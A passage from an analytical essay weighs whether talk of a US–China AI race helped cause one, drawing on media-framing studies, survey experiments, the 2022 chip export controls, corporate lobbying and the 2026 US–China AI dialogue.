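Ding's theory, applied to AI, supports Lee's view of how a country wins but not his confidence about which country will. China has made diffusion its policy, but Ding found that it had done much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Current evidence is mixed. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on an Alibaba model. In the Chinese city of Liuzhou, a company went from building its first humanoid robot of a new type to its thousandth in six months, helped by 200 million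 RMB from the city. Yet Chen and Rithmire find that AI deployment in China is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and that overinvestment has strained public finances. If Ding is right about the timescale, nobody will know the result for decades.

Writers who expect AGI soon reply that AI would break this pattern because, unlike electricity, it could help design better versions of itself. The leader would then need to spread the technology only to its own research department, and might gain overwhelming power before most of the economy had changed, as in *AI 2027*.

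The disagreement is about how much AI can speed up its own development, and how much an advantage in the laboratory is worth without factories, armies and companies that can use it. Ding's cases provide no evidence on the first question, because no earlier technology did research. They still apply to the second, though AGI scenarios tend to assume that the AI will solve the problem of adoption too.

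There is a little evidence about the speed-up. Rhodium's analysts note that leading laboratories have begun to use their own models to develop the next ones. If this were already giving the leaders a growing advantage, the gap in ability should widen even if the gap in months stayed the same. Open and closed models were 8 points apart in early 2026, about the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months later. An average lag of four months therefore matched what had recently been eight months of progress. This is consistent with an accelerating frontier, but ability rises in jumps as new models are released, and a few months of data are too few to distinguish acceleration from one good release.

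The gap in months has neither closed nor widened sharply since 2023. This counts against predictions that China would overtake quickly, and it does not yet support the idea that a small lead reinforces itself. Chinese laboratories' imitation of American models may explain much of this pattern, because a follower can imitate only what it can see. ChinaTalk's article points out that if American companies held each new model back for six more months to test it, Chinese laboratories would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. If a company used a powerful model only for its own research, rivals would see even less of it, and public tests would understate the company's lead.

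How long a lead needs to last also depends on what its holder wants it for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down for safety only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian recalls in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

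## Did the talk of a race help to cause one?

Amodei believes democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, which assumes that China is racing. In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that people who believe a rival is about to overtake them may start the race they fear. For talk of a US–China race to have helped cause one, it must have changed what American voters or officials wanted, officials must have acted on that change, and China must have competed harder as a result. Researchers have measured parts of the first step, but the evidence on the other two comes mostly from the record of who did what and when.

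### Counting the words

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between governments or companies, in phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". It then sorted these descriptions by whether the writer was explaining the world, urging people to change it, or criticizing the idea of a race.

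The number of articles about an AI race grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan and Schmidt's warning. Most writers used the idea of a race to explain rather than urge action. The Americans who most often used it to urge action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, those who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments, though a search of English-language outlets would miss most of what Chinese officials say.

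A year later, in a larger count, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources for *Contending Frames* (2021) and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared competition with three other common themes: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles of 2020. More than 95 percent of AI articles used none of the four themes, and many of those were plain financial news.

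These numbers make it unlikely that race talk filled the press before 2021, but they are a poor measure of talk about China. A computer search counted words like "rivalry" close to a mention of AI, so it included competition between companies and did not distinguish calls to win an arms race from warnings against one. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, published 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. Over 40 percent of the uses came in 2020 alone, a rise in volume that the small share does not show. The count also ends two years before ChatGPT was released.

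### What the messages did to opinion

The nearest thing to a test of the words themselves is a survey experiment. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Every respondent in this part of the survey read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some also read one of three short news articles, which the researchers assigned at random:

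- One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- One warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Neither the article about staying ahead nor the one with Hawking had a detectable effect. Only Musk's warning lowered support for military investment. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter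 of the same study, reports a 27 percent drop, while the study's summary describes support as falling "slightly", so the size of the effect is unclear.

The direct appeal to beat China did not sway readers, but this is weak evidence against Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of one more article on people who had already heard about a race. Measuring the effect of the race description itself would require a group that had never heard it.

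Later surveys suggest that the American public came to accept the description. In 2018, 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent rated America's that highly. By July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Zhang and Dafoe, citing Lee's book, thought stories about China catching up might explain the 2018 result. DeepSeek's success could explain much of the 2026 result.

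Accepting that the US and China were in an AI race did not persuade people to support the policies that politicians base on that idea. In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between strict rules for AI and keeping the American lead. A majority chose the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). If race talk changed American policy, it probably did so by persuading a much smaller group of people.

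*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Witnesses from industry often tied American values to lightly regulated AI and warned against copying China's approach, and several senators then made the same connection. That order suggests the witnesses persuaded the senators, but the senators had already heard the argument from Zuckerberg in 2018, the year Senator Warner recommended Lee's book.

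### What became of the Commission's proposals

The Commission's proposals were specific enough to compare with what the government did next. Congress put early recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which is a clear case of influence. The record after the final report is more mixed.

| Proposal | What happened | Case for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse China licences for advanced chipmaking machines | Washington restricted them in October 2022; the Netherlands and Japan followed in part in 2023 | Fairly strong: similar content, and some of the same people |
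| Let China buy AI chips, with reporting and certification | Washington restricted the best chips outright in October 2022 | Weak: the government went much further |
| Public money and tax credits for chip factories | The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided both | Moderate: senators had introduced a similar bill in June 2020 |
| A fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI | The request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 | Unclear: a rise, but well short of the proposal |
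| A technology council under the vice president | Biden did not create one | None |
| Persuade China to promise that only humans may launch nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi agreed on this in 2024 | Likeness only |

It is easy to mistake the funding of chip factories for a result of the Commission's work. Congress funded the factories 17 months after the Commission recommended them, but the bill predated the Commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage had given Congress reasons to act that had nothing to do with AI.

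The government openly rejected the Commission's most specific goal. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded after the Commission closed, so the Commission's old circle clearly had the administration's attention.

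### How the October 2022 controls were made

The new rules came three weeks later. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls them a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. They aimed to limit computing power across China, whereas earlier US restrictions had targeted particular Chinese companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020.

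Transformer, drawing on *WIRED*, traces the key work to a group of officials that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Chhabra and Buchanan both took technology posts in the White House, and the group had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Khan and Flynn, who had explained in 2020 why China could not replace foreign chipmaking machines, were also at CSET. A small group had therefore worked out where China was vulnerable before the government decided to use that knowledge. This is better evidence of influence than similarities between documents, but it is second-hand, and Transformer wrongly lists model weights among the items restricted in 2022. Washington first moved to control those in January 2025.

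It is harder to say whether talk of a race persuaded these officials. Matheny and his colleagues may have already believed in the danger, in which case that belief led to both the Commission's report and the chip controls. Matheny had also left government to run the research organization RAND three months before the rules appeared. Transformer says worry about AGI partly drove the controls, but the government's stated reasons were Chinese weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The rules came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, and Transformer dates the administration's growing concern about AGI to the months after ChatGPT's release. So fear of losing a race to AGI probably explains the tighter rules of 2023 and 2024 better than it explains the original ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios as reporting that, by January 2025, Biden's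 senior officials were privately saying they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

China's response is the part of the story that best fits the idea of a self-fulfilling race. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have reason to push harder for a self-sufficient chip supply chain, and the 15th Five-Year Plan uses its strongest language on chips. But China set up its chip fund in 2014, so American policy at most sped up an existing effort. There is much less sign of an effect on AGI, because Beijing has not gathered its compute into one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, but this has not visibly happened.

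One small piece of evidence about Chinese debate comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who described a meeting in Shanghai to Transformer. It took place in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

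### Who gained from the story

A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell traces how technology companies have used the race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's article draws heavily on it. Liu wrote the article and Hashim edits Transformer, so the paper and the article count as one source. The article discloses these ties, and also that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at CSET and RAND.

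Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". This is the most striking case, because nothing in the known Chinese record points to such a project at that date. But it is a poor example of race talk changing policy, because OpenAI eventually got its billions from Microsoft rather than the government.

Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in 2018 about Chinese competitors was more typical of what followed. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. In 2024 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30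 times in its comments on the 2025 AI plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Google's submission.

The defence companies had even more to gain. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This doesn't show that the warnings led to the contracts, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to want the software.

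Companies have invoked China on opposite sides of the debate over export controls, so Sacks cannot have been quite right when he told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Anthropic wants tight controls on chips so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company used the race story to argue for the policy that suited it, so the story could not settle the dispute. It had a clearer effect on regulation, where most of the companies were on the same side.

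A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of this one are sincere. The chip controls, the American policy that has hurt China most, came more from researchers and officials than from companies with a product to protect. Those researchers were funded by Open Philanthropy, though, which had its own views and had given OpenAI $30 million.

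### The case that rivalry would have come anyway

One argument that the talk hardly mattered is that the military rivalry came first. In 2014 the Pentagon, with Robert Work as deputy secretary, began a programme to offset Chinese and Russian advances in missiles and other weapons, and Work soon put AI and autonomous machines at its centre. China was modernizing its armed forces for reasons that included Taiwan and the American navy. On this view, both militaries would have wanted deep learning once they saw what it could do, and each would have watched the other. Jervis's security dilemma requires only two wary states, so it could have arisen without any talk of a race.

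Trade disputes also pushed the two countries toward a race. The 2018 tariffs followed an American investigation into forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property in many industries. American officials acted against Huawei mainly over sanctions, spying and 5G networks. Any country that depended on imported chips would have tried harder to make its own after seeing one of its largest companies cut off by the United States.

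Chinese leaders also had ambitions that did not come from American speeches. The 2017 plan described AI as an international competition more than three months before Schmidt told his Washington audience about it, and Beijing had already shut Google and Facebook out of its market. The most intense race may also have been between companies rather than countries. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the strong version of the US–China race a fiction and says that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He means this as a criticism of race talk, but it also weakens the claim that such talk helped to cause a race. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have raced one another without a Chinese rival, stories about China are not needed to explain the speed of AI development.

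Tariffs, military competition and a Chinese chip industry would very probably have existed if nobody had ever said "AI race". But the wider rivalry is a less convincing explanation for why Washington chose in 2022 to hold back China's AI computing in general, and then kept extending the rules. Officials had to believe that AI mattered more than other technologies and that the size of the lead mattered too, as the Commission, CSET and the writers on AGI had argued for years. He and Heeks list "self-reinforced militarisation" among the charges that critics make against talk of an AI cold war. The charge seems fair for chips, where each side's measures have given the other a reason to respond with more. For AI as a whole, the talk seems to have intensified and steered an existing rivalry more than it started one.

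### Talking while competing

Critics also say that talk of a race shuts out cooperation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says that working with China is "anathema" to many in the American AI industry and government because they think so much in terms of competition. This claim can be tested against the events of 2026, when the administration that had declared a race for global dominance began talks with China.

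Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons had achieved little, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, but officials were now worried about hacking after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. At a meeting in Manhattan in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, the two presidents had agreed to the system in Washington. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would be held by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said it respected the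 American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen three days later. Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Many of the Americans Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 did not think competing and cooperating were mutually exclusive either.

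Race talk does not rule out cooperation, but there is some support for the milder claim that it limits what the two sides can agree on. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreements so far require neither country to give up speed, chips or a weapon it wants. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because America is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That limit comes from the competition itself and would remain if everyone stopped calling it a race. Keeping chips out of the talks may even have helped, and the Commission had wanted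 to shield security talks from political quarrels in the same way.

The argument that the US is in a race with China could still hinder the alert system. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were bad enough to tell the other country about. In the United States, companies have fought this sort of rule by warning that China would take the lead.
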